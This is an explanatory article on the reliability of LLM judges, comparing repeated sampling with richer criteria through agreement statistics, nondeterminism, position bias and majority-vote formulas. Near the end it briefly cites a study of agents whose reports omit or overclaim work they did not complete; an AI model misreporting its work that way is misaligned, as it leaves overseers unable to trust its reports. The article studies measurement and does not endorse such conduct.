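# Making LLM judges more reliable: repeated sampling compared with richer evaluation criteria

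## What is an LLM judge, and how is its reliability measured?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score, rank or choose between pieces of text, most often the output of other language models. Developers use LLM judges to compare chatbots on benchmarks, to supply the reward signal when they train a model, and to filter candidate answers before a user sees one. LLM judges appeal to developers because they are faster and cheaper than human evaluators. A judge call takes seconds, while the graduate-level researchers timed in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took an average of 7.3 minutes to compare a pair of answers from an easy set and 10.4 minutes for a pair from a hard one.

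An LLM judge may change its verdict when asked the same question again, and its verdict may differ from the one people would give. Evaluators commonly try two remedies. One is repeated sampling, which means asking the same judge the same question several times and combining the answers. The other is writing richer criteria that describe in more detail what the judge should look for. Repeated sampling can reduce noise, the part of the judge's error that varies each time it is asked, but not systematic error, the part that stays the same. Only experiments can show whether richer criteria reduce systematic error, and interpreting them requires attention to what each one measured.

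The method took its present form in 2023. Earlier automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE mostly counted the words that a text shared with a human-written one, which measures quality poorly when many different answers would be good. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to score news summaries against written criteria. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation), compared with 0.474 for the best earlier metric tested. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to choose between chatbots' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and compared its choices with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. That paper also gave the method its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge".

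### What goes into a call and what comes out

A judge call is a prompt that contains the task, the output to assess, instructions for assessing it and, in some cases, a reference answer. The prompt Liu and colleagues use to score summaries is typical. It asks the model to rate one summary of a news article on one quality, such as coherence. It then defines that quality, sets a scale from 1 to 5, and lists steps that the model itself had written from the definition (read the article, check the summary against it, assign a score). The article and the summary follow, and the prompt ends with a form that has a blank for the score. Coherence is a criterion, a stated quality or requirement that the judge must assess. A rubric is a set of criteria, and rubrics vary widely in kind and detail.

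A reference answer is an example of a good answer that the judge can compare with the output. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reproduces MT-Bench prompts that give the judge a reference answer for math questions and tell it to start from that answer. The prompt for general questions only names factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten math questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. With the plain prompt, it passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. That fell to 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand without seeing the answers.

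In pointwise scoring, the judge scores a single output on its own. In pairwise comparison, it sees two outputs and picks the better one or declares a tie. In ranking, which some papers call the listwise format, it sees several outputs at once and puts them in order.

Pointwise scoring needs fewer calls than pairwise comparison when there are many outputs. Scoring *n* outputs pointwise takes *n* calls, while comparing every pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Six answers to one question make 15 pairs, which take 30 calls if the evaluator shows each pair in both orders, a common precaution because many judges favor one position. However, as Zheng and colleagues noted, pointwise scoring may miss subtle differences that a side-by-side comparison picks up.

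An evaluator can convert one format into another. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) converts all three formats into pairwise preferences, treating the output with the higher score or better rank as the preferred one. This conversion can lose information. If a judge scores two essays 4 out of 5, the result is a tie, even if the same judge would have picked a winner when comparing them directly.

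### One call is one draw

A language model chooses each word or word fragment it writes, including its verdict when it acts as a judge, by assigning a probability to every possible option and then selecting one. As Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) stress in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, a judge therefore has a probability distribution over verdicts, and its written answer shows only the most likely verdict or a single random draw.

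An LLM judge might give a particular summary a score of 2 with probability 0.1, 3 with probability 0.5 and 4 with probability 0.4. Two evaluators who each ask it once could then get a 3 and a 4, even though neither made a mistake and both used the same judge and summary. The average of the distribution is 0.1 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.3, which no single call can return if the judge answers in whole numbers.

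Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's output is. At temperature 1, the model samples according to its probabilities. At temperature 0, it takes the most probable option, so the judge in the example would answer 3 nearly every time. The evaluator would then see a steady score and could not tell that half of the probability was on other scores. If the model's provider exposes the probabilities, the evaluator can read the distribution from one call. GPT-4 did not expose them in 2023, so Liu and colleagues drew 20 samples at temperature 1 and used the frequencies as estimates. But when the judge writes a chain of thought, meaning reasoning that precedes the verdict, the final probabilities depend on that reasoning, and another run may produce different reasoning and a different verdict.

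### Agreeing with itself and agreeing with people

Consistency is how far a judge agrees with itself across repeated runs, and human agreement is how far its verdicts match those of human raters. A judge can be consistent and still wrong, although people often take consistency as a sign of human agreement. For example, suppose a judge always prefers the longer of two answers, and the shorter answer is correct in all 100 pairs of a test set. The judge would return the same 100 wrong verdicts on every run, giving it perfect consistency and zero accuracy. A majority vote, which takes the most frequent verdict for each pair, would not correct any of these errors, however many runs it included.

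Consistency between runs cannot show whether a judge usually matches the human label or usually contradicts it. Suppose an item has two possible verdicts and the judge matches the human label with probability *p*. Two independent runs then agree with each other with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 0.82 both when *p* = 0.9 and when *p* = 0.1. The agreement rate depends only on how far *p* is from 0.5.

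Real judges show a milder form of this problem. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and repeated each evaluation three to five times in their consistency runs. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had self-agreement of 0.95 or higher. Every pair of answers appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have split the wins evenly between the two answer slots. Instead, the share of wins that went to one slot differed from one half by 0.192 for Qwen and 0.125 for Gemini. All of these runs used temperature 0, which pushes self-agreement toward 1 regardless of the quality of the verdicts, so the high consistency is not very impressive.

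Measuring a judge's accuracy requires correct labels from a source other than the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built short science answers so that the correct verdict on each checklist item was known in advance, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark them. The judge was wrong on 4.72% of items overall. It accepted 10.4% of the items that were absent from the answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so nearly all its errors were lenient. Rerunning the judge would not have revealed this without the correct labels. According to Zhu, agreement across repeated samples of one prompt measures only the randomness of text generation.

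A judge can be "reliable" in the sense of being consistent and still judge poorly. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) measures whether verdicts stay the same when only surface features such as length or format change, and separately whether they change when the quality under assessment changes. Judges scored 0.945 on the first measure, which is a stricter test of consistency than repeating the same prompt, but 0.319 on the second.

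### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. Its weakness is that two raters will agree fairly often by luck, and more often still if one verdict is much commoner than the other. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement to expect if each rater handed out verdicts at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose a judge and a person each mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail:

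| | Person: pass | Person: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: pass** | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| **Judge: fail** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 80 + 5 answers, so pₒ is 0.85. By chance, both would pass an answer with probability 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 and both would fail it with probability 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015, so pₑ is 0.78. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. The judge's accuracy is 85%, but a judge that passed every answer would have the same accuracy here and a kappa of 0.

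If accuracy stays at 85% but the verdicts are more balanced, with 45 joint passes, 40 joint fails, 10 answers that only the judge passes and 5 that only the person passes, chance agreement drops to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.70. Kappa therefore depends on the mix of items as well as on the judge, which makes it risky to compare kappas across datasets. Norman and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5 has a kappa of 0.435 on MT-Bench, 0.653 on JudgeBench and 0.873 on RewardBench. The ranking of judges also changes between datasets. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Comparisons of methods, such as repeated sampling and a better rubric, need to use the same items.

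The treatment of ties can affect measured agreement as much as the correction for chance. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of MT-Bench votes when they left out ties, but on 66% when they included ties and verdicts that flipped when the answers swapped places. Ties, rather than chance, probably also explain part of the gap that Norman and colleagues found on MT-Bench, where raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Their raw figure excludes ties and their kappa apparently does not. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 84.9% of human labels and had a kappa of 0.511. With two equally common verdicts, 84.9% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.70. Smaller gaps are common elsewhere. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites one study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

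Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it can handle any number of raters, missing labels, and scales on which a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Kendall's tau measures how much two raters agree on the order of items. It is the share of item pairs that they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, and some variants adjust for ties.

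Researchers use alpha to measure both a judge's consistency (treating repeated runs as separate raters) and its agreement with people, so it is important to check which one a reported alpha measures. On MT-Bench, Haldar and Hockenmaier report an alpha of 0.563 between repeated runs of Qwen 3 and 0.426 between Qwen 3 and people.

Tau measures only whether the judge ranks items in the same order as people, so a judge that marks every essay two points below the human grade gets a perfect tau without ever giving the right grade. This is harmless if the aim is to rank systems but serious if there is a pass mark. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore reports rank correlation, the average size of the judge's deviations and a kappa for pass or fail. The choice of measure can also reverse a result. Liu and colleagues found that averaging GPT-4's scores, weighted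 by their estimated probabilities, raised Spearman's rank correlation with people from 0.502 to 0.514 but lowered Kendall's tau from 0.446 to 0.418. They attributed the higher tau of the unaveraged scores to the many ties that whole numbers produce, and considered it misleading.

### Why people are the yardstick

A kappa of 0.6 between a judge and an expert is hard to interpret without knowing how well experts agree with each other. If two experts reach 0.9, the judge is a poor substitute for either, but if they also reach only 0.6, replacing one with the judge loses little by this measure. Agreement between people is the natural baseline because the alternative to the judge is usually another human rater, and human raters do not agree perfectly.

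*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,100 tasks in law and finance. For 101 of the tasks, two experts and several LLM judges marked whether answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each criterion. The best judge, GPT-4.1, had an average kappa of 0.605 with the experts, compared with 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.589. GPT-4.1 can fairly be described as about as good as a second expert. Its lead of 0.016 is too small to show that it outdid the experts, since only two took part, and they were slightly ahead (0.813 against 0.802) on macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives the rarer verdict equal weight.

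*DeepSurvey* (2026) compares machine-written literature surveys, and *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses a judge to check, among other things, whether submissions rely on memorization.

| Source | Measure | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | kappa | 0.605 | 0.589 |
| *DeepSurvey* | kappa | 0.646 | 0.696 |
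| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (memorization) | kappa | 0.77 | 0.62–0.88 |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier (MT-Bench, Qwen 3) | alpha | 0.426 | 0.478 |
| Zheng and colleagues (MT-Bench, GPT-4, no ties) | raw agreement | 85% | 81% |

The figure of 0.77 compares the judge with the pooled labels of five experts, while the range beside it compares experts in pairs. Pooling removes some individual error, so the comparison slightly favors the judge.

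A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, as GPT-4 did on MT-Bench. Suppose each person gives the majority verdict 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two people then agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, but a judge that always gave the majority verdict would agree with a randomly chosen person in 80%. Human agreement is therefore a standard for replacing one rater, not a strict upper limit on a judge's score.

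The human judgments used to measure an LLM judge's reliability are themselves inconsistent. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4's reasoning to people who had disagreed with its verdicts. They considered the reasoning reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%, so some of what counts as judge error is probably human error. Feng and colleagues found that on complex tasks, about a third of people's pairwise verdicts changed when the order of the two answers was swapped. Measured reliability also depends on who supplies the labels. For ratings of news summaries, Haldar and Hockenmaier calculated an alpha among experts of 0.798 on factual accuracy and 0.398 on relevance. Between experts and crowdworkers, alpha was at most 0.247 on each of the four qualities rated, so a judge that closely matched one group would have to disagree with the other.

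## Why does a judge change its verdict, and which errors never change?

An LLM judge may change its verdict because the model samples its words at random, or because the servers round numbers slightly differently between calls. The verdict may also change when the evaluator alters something that should not matter, such as the order of the answers or the wording of the prompt. Replacing the judge with another model changes verdicts too. Most of these effects are larger when the answers are close in quality. Other errors recur on every run, and a simple formula shows how much they limit the benefit of repeated sampling.

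### Random sampling

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge two answers to each of 29 questions. Each judge compared every pair 50 times at temperature 1. The answers were deliberately close in quality. One came from GPT-4o-mini and the other from GPT-4o, and the judges gave these average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10.

Yagubyan defines a question's flip rate as the share of trials whose verdict differed from the most common one. The flip rate averaged 13.6%, with almost no difference between the judges, but it varied a lot between questions. GPT-4o-mini never flipped on 11 of the 29 questions and GPT-4.1-mini never flipped on 14, while each judge had a flip rate above 20% on 8 questions (28%). The highest flip rate was 56%, on a reasoning question where the most common verdict was a tie.

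Yagubyan then drew smaller random sets from the 50 trials and checked how often their majority vote matched the majority of all 50. A single trial matched 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took about 3 trials, and reaching 95% took 11 on average. The 14 most stable questions needed 3 trials to reach 95%, while the other 15 needed 15 trials to reach 90% and more than 50 to reach 95%.

The study had no human labels, so the target in this calculation is the judge's own usual verdict. Running 11 trials recovers that verdict, which may be wrong. Yagubyan's estimate of about 14 "incorrect" outcomes per run of a 100-question benchmark therefore counts departures from the judge's usual verdict, not mistakes. On the closest questions, the majority verdict can also change from one batch of trials to the next. If a judge prefers one answer with probability 0.54 and the other with 0.46, a fresh batch of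 50 trials will put the less preferred answer ahead about a quarter of the time.

Repeated pointwise scores for the same answer also varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on the 10-point scale. The average gap between the two answers' mean scores was smaller, at 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, so a single score of 8 against a single 9 is weak evidence of a difference. Yagubyan attributes 44.7% of the variance in the scores to noise, but nearly all of these answers scored around 9. The same noise would be a smaller share of the variance among answers of more mixed quality.

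Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight judges three times each at temperature 0.6. One benchmark was SummaC, where the judge marks whether a summary is factually consistent with its source. There they also compared the verdicts with human labels, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones.

| Judge | Alpha between runs, SummaC | Alpha between runs, MT-Bench | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no sampling |
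|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

None of the judges reached an alpha of 0.8, a common threshold for good agreement. Qwen 3, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of MT-Bench items.

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning sampling off hurts accuracy, but the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the standard deviation between single runs. The gains from voting are clearer, at 1.2 to 2.5 points, but small compared with the errors that remain. Qwen 3 was about 20 points short of perfect accuracy, and a vote of three recovered little more than one of those points.

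### What remains at temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 should remove random sampling. When Yagubyan repeated the pairwise comparisons at temperature 0, with 10 trials per question, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, though one question still had a flip rate of 50%. Yagubyan suggests that the remaining flips come from the way OpenAI's servers process requests. They could also arise because the experiment shuffled the order of the two answers between trials. A judge that always picked the first answer on some question would flip about half the time, even if its computation were repeatable.

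*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) kept the order fixed and still found that verdicts changed. Four judges, all running on Google's cloud platform at temperature 0, compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer, ten times per item. On the two pairwise benchmarks, the share of pairs of runs that disagreed ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This measure gives higher numbers than Yagubyan's. If nine runs favor one answer and the tenth favors the other, Yagubyan's flip rate is 10%, but 9 of the 45 pairs of runs disagree, which is 20%.

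The instability was concentrated in a few items. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, 4.9% of pairs of runs disagreed when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge. Among the items where its verdict ever changed, about 40% of pairs disagreed, which is between the rates that a 7–3 and an 8–2 split of the ten runs would produce. Those items must therefore make up about an eighth of the total.

The likely cause of a changed verdict is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up the sums inside the model. The batch size depends on how busy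 the server is, which the evaluator can neither see nor control. Thinking Machines also shows that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results, which is evidence against the common explanation that results vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

These differences affect only the last digits of the model's scores for possible next words, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they can change the output when the top two options are almost tied. Within a chain of thought, one such change can alter the verdict. Ayyagari offers rounding as a hypothesis for the flips in that study but did not test it.

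Much of this noise cancels out when an evaluator averages over many items. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the same models made up the top three and the top five in all ten runs. The less stable Claude Sonnet judges changed their top three or top five in about half of run pairs. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o mini scored 200 items per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, which is narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbors in the ranking.

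### Order, wording and choice of judge

A judge biased toward one position makes the same error on every run when the answers always appear in the same order. Shuffling the order makes its verdicts vary between runs, so the bias looks like noise.

Position bias differs greatly between models, even within a family. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, the share of wins going to one position differed from one half by 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4, a newer model, also showed the bias, with a difference of 0.083. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) swapped the order of the answers in LLMBar, a set of 419 adversarial comparisons. The swap changed 32.0% of verdicts from the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and between 11.7% and 14.7% from four MiniMax models.

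Yagubyan also reports a position bias, based on GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoring response A on 21 of 29 questions. But the order varied between trials, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers labeled A, so the judge may instead have preferred its own writing, as Yagubyan acknowledges.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the order. Yagubyan wrote two prompts meant to be equivalent and tried both on ten questions, with 20 trials per prompt for each judge. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases (25%). This probably overstates the effect of wording alone, because two batches of 20 trials on a close question can produce different majorities even with the same prompt. The second prompt also included the instruction to "think step by step", which changes the method as well as the phrasing. Still, an evaluator who uses only one prompt will never see this variation, because any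 error the wording causes will recur in every run.

Changing the judge model has a larger effect. Yagubyan's two judges had the same majority verdict on 22 of 29 questions (76%), with a kappa of 0.51. Each verdict already summarized 50 trials, so more trials would not have removed most of the disagreement. Ayyagari found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude Sonnet judges ranked 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders on Arena-Hard, although cut-off answers may have affected those figures. On MT-Bench, average scores differed by about 2 points out of 10 depending on the judge.

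A newer or larger judge is not always better, and no judge tested by Yang and colleagues was best on every dataset. On LLMBar, accuracy rose with model size, from 0.463 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.617 for the 4B version and 0.678 for the 32B version. But on PandaLM, another set of pairwise comparisons, the 32B model scored slightly below the 1.7B model (0.769 against 0.779). Moving from one MiniMax release to the next brought no statistically significant gain on any of the study's three pairwise datasets.

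### Close and ill-defined items

Feng and colleagues tested how the closeness of the answers in quality affects a judge. Their easy set contained answers from six models of very different ability, while their hard set contained six answers from a single model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of the 13 judges, contradicted itself on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard pairs when the order of the answers was reversed. When a different person judged each order, the two people contradicted each other on 14.5% of easy pairs and about a third of hard pairs. Part of the instability therefore comes from the pairs themselves, and a judge that changes its verdict on a close pair may be doing so because the answers are about equally good.

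Ayyagari's results fit this pattern. In a pilot study comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different verdicts in about 2.9% of run pairs. In the main study, which compared ten models with an old version of GPT-4, the rate was 0.13%. The main study also used a stricter answer format, so the closeness of the answers may not explain the whole difference.

Harder items destabilize some judges but not others. Norman and colleagues found that the median share of verdicts that changed with the order rose from 0.09 on MT-Bench to 0.17 on JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness on harder questions. GPT-4o-mini's share tripled to 0.380. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more stable on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

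A vague criterion might also make a judge change its verdict, as a close pair can. When Haldar and Hockenmaier asked judges to rate summaries on four qualities, all three judges had low agreement with themselves on fluency, while two were fairly consistent on coherence and factual accuracy. The prompt defined fluency only as grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure, and did not describe a 3 or a 4. The judges may therefore have had to decide the boundaries between scores again on each run, but the experiment did not test other definitions. Fluency scores may also have been unstable because most of the summaries were about equally fluent.

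### Noise and systematic error in one formula

A simple model of a pointwise score shows what repeated sampling can and cannot remove. Suppose that each score a judge gives an item is

score = true quality + *b* + noise

where *b* is the systematic error, the same in every run, and the noise averages zero with variance *s*². If the evaluator takes the mean score of *k* samples, the true quality and *b* are unaffected, while the variance of the noise falls to *s*²/*k*. The expected squared error is then

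*b*² + *s*²/*k*

For example, let *b* be 0.5 points and *s* be 1 point. The expected squared error under four arrangements is:

| | *b* = 0.5 | *b* halved to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| **One sample** | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| **Mean of eight samples** | 0.375 | 0.19 |

Noise accounts for 1.00 of the original error of 1.25, so sampling eight times helps far more here than halving the systematic error *b*. Eight samples reduce the noise contribution to 0.125, while the systematic error still contributes 0.25. More samples can never bring the total below 0.25, but halving *b* at that point cuts the total in half. With *b* = 1 and *s* = 0.5, halving *b* helps more because it reduces the error from 1.25 to 0.50, while eight samples reduce it only to 1.03.

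In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) splits a judge's error in the same way and notes that more judge calls do not shrink the systematic part. This part can be large. In the paper's experiments, judges called once per answer approved between 38% and 94% of incorrect answers.

Pairwise verdicts behave similarly. If a judge picks the wrong answer 60% of the time on a pair, a majority vote of 11 independent samples will be wrong about 75% of the time. Voting makes the judge more consistent but less accurate on that pair.

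Yang and colleagues' results suggest that for some judges most of the error is systematic. They sampled each judge repeatedly at temperature 0.7 and measured the correlation between its errors across samples. A correlation of 1 would mean that the samples for any given item were either all right or all wrong. On LLMBar, the correlation ranged from 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and from 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax judges. For Qwen3-1.7B, taking the majority verdict of five samples raised accuracy only from 0.463 to 0.482.

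The formula assumes that noise is independent across samples. The high correlations that Yang and colleagues found could arise even if this assumption holds, because *b* surely differs between items. Samples of the same item share its value of *b*, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Caching violates the assumption more clearly. If the provider stores the first response and returns it again, eight calls contain only one draw, and the expected squared error stays at 1.25. Ayyagari took no steps to prevent caching and therefore treats the measured flip rates as lower bounds.

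Whether an effect counts as *b* or *s* also depends on what the evaluator holds fixed. The effect of a particular prompt belongs to *b* if every sample uses that prompt. If each sample uses a different wording, the effect becomes part of the noise, and averaging can reduce it.

Richer criteria are usually meant to reduce *b*, but they may change *s* as well. When Feng and colleagues had judges write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair of answers to that question, contradictory verdicts fell by 16.1%. They argue that judges otherwise shift their standards from one pair to the next. Their measure combines position bias with random noise, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from reducing each. Instructions can also make a judge less stable, as Yagubyan's second prompt generally did. In the example above, criteria that halved *b* and lowered *s* from 1 to 0.8 would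 reduce the error of a single sample to 0.70, compared with 1.06 if they only halved *b*.

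## How much does repeated sampling help, and how should the samples be combined?

Taking a majority vote over repeated samples raises accuracy on items where the judge is usually right and lowers it on items where the judge is usually wrong, so accuracy over a whole test set can rise a lot, barely change or fall. When the judge gives numerical scores, the evaluator can also combine them by taking the median or the mean, and the mean usually works better than either the median or the vote.

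### The majority-vote formula

Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers with probability *p* on a particular pair, and the evaluator asks it *k* times, where *k* is odd so that the vote cannot tie. If the samples are independent, exactly *j* of them are correct with probability C(*k*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻ʲ, where C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* samples out of *k*. The majority is right when more than half of the samples are right, so

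P(majority correct) = Σ C(*k*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = (*k* + 1)/2 to *j* = *k*

With five samples and *p* = 0.7, the probability of exactly three correct verdicts is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309. The probabilities of four and five correct verdicts are 0.360 and 0.168, so the probability that the majority is correct is 0.837. With *p* = 0.4, the three probabilities are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, which add up to 0.317.

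| Accuracy of one verdict on the item | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| 55% | 57.5% | 59.3% | 62.1% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

Voting pushes each item toward the verdict the judge gives most often, so it can raise consistency while lowering accuracy. If a single call is correct with probability *p* = 0.4, two single calls agree 52% of the time and two separate five-sample votes agree 57% of the time, but voting lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%.

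Mouzouni shows that when a judge has more than two options, the correct verdict only has to be more likely than each of the others, even if its probability is below one half. A judge that gives the correct verdict with probability 0.4 and two wrong ones with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25 will get the item right if the evaluator takes enough samples.

Close items, where *p* is near one half, need many samples. Mouzouni derives a bound for *p* above one half: ln(1/δ) / (2(*p* − ½)²) samples are enough to keep the chance of a wrong majority at or below δ. For *p* = 0.7 and a 1% chance of error, the bound is 58 samples. This is conservative, since the exact formula gives 31. At *p* = 0.55, the bound rises to 922. These figures assume independent calls. If the calls are correlated, for instance because the provider updates the model partway through, each one adds less information. By Mouzouni's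 approximation, ten calls with a correlation of 0.1 give about as much information as five independent ones.

### What average accuracy hides

It is tempting to take a judge's accuracy on a test set, put it into the formula as *p*, and read off the gain from voting. This works only if the judge is equally accurate on every item. Three judges with the same average accuracy can respond to voting very differently:

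| Judge | Accuracy, one vote | Accuracy, five votes |
|---|---|---|
| Right 70% of the time on every item | 70% | 83.7% |
| Right 90% of the time on 60% of items, 40% of the time on the rest | 70% | 72.2% |
| Always right on 60% of items, right 25% of the time on the rest | 70% | 64.1% |

When Yang and colleagues put each judge's average accuracy into the formula, its predictions had a median error of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM. They then let *p* vary between items according to a beta distribution, setting its shape from the judge's average accuracy and the correlation between its errors across samples. The median error dropped to 0.8 points on LLMBar and 0.4 on PandaLM.

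If the correlation is high in this model, *p* is near 0 or near 1 on most items, so voting can change the result on only a few. For a judge with an average accuracy of 70% and a correlation of 0.7, close to what Yang and colleagues measured for the MiniMax judges on LLMBar, the corrected formula predicts that five votes will raise accuracy to 70.6%, while the uncorrected formula predicts 83.7%.

One of the study's results fits neither formula. Qwen3-1.7B was right less than half the time on LLMBar, so both formulas predict that voting would lower its accuracy, but five votes raised it by 1.9 points. The gain is about eight of the 419 comparisons, so it may be due to chance. The study also appears to have drawn the votes at a higher temperature than the single verdicts, which could explain some of the gain.

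### Gains in practice

Measured gains are mostly a few points or less. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested voting on tasks where the judge decides whether a long output meets one criterion. Some outputs were research reports, averaging 7,100 tokens (words or word fragments). Others were complete records of a coding agent's work, averaging 49,400. Six judges, sampled at temperature 1, voted on a fixed fifth of the items. On the research reports, nine votes improved balanced accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.9 points over one vote. The effects on the coding records were larger and less uniform:

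| Judge | Change with 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +3.3 | +4.3 | +4.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +2.3 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.6 | −0.1 | −3.6 |

Peng and colleagues suggest three to five votes as a starting range, since most of the improvement came by then. They explain the decline of GPT-OSS-120B with the majority-vote formula. On 19.8% of the coding criteria, this judge was wrong in most of its nine runs, and there its accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 2.4% with seven. (With nine votes it is zero by construction, because the same nine runs define the group.)

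This explanation is right in principle but cannot account for the whole drop. Losing every correct verdict in that group would lower ordinary accuracy by 10.5% of 19.8%, or about 2.1 points, and voting helped on the other criteria. The rest must come from how balanced accuracy weights the items. The agent failed only 145 of the 843 coding criteria in the full benchmark, so the subset probably contained about 29 failed criteria. Peng and colleagues also average over four categories of criteria, so a single changed verdict among those 29 can move the score by nearly two points. Differences of a point or two in the table are therefore weak evidence.

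Some judges change their verdicts so rarely that voting makes little difference. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 runs in which an agent had not covered everything it was supposed to. It judged each run eight times, deciding whether the agent's report admitted this, omitted it or claimed otherwise. All eight verdicts agreed on 91.1% of the runs, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. Resampling changed each of the study's main rates by less than one percentage point. By contrast, the two small judges that Yagubyan tested on deliberately close answers needed 11 trials on average to reach 95% by a similar measure. Both results measure only how consistent the verdicts were, not whether they were correct.

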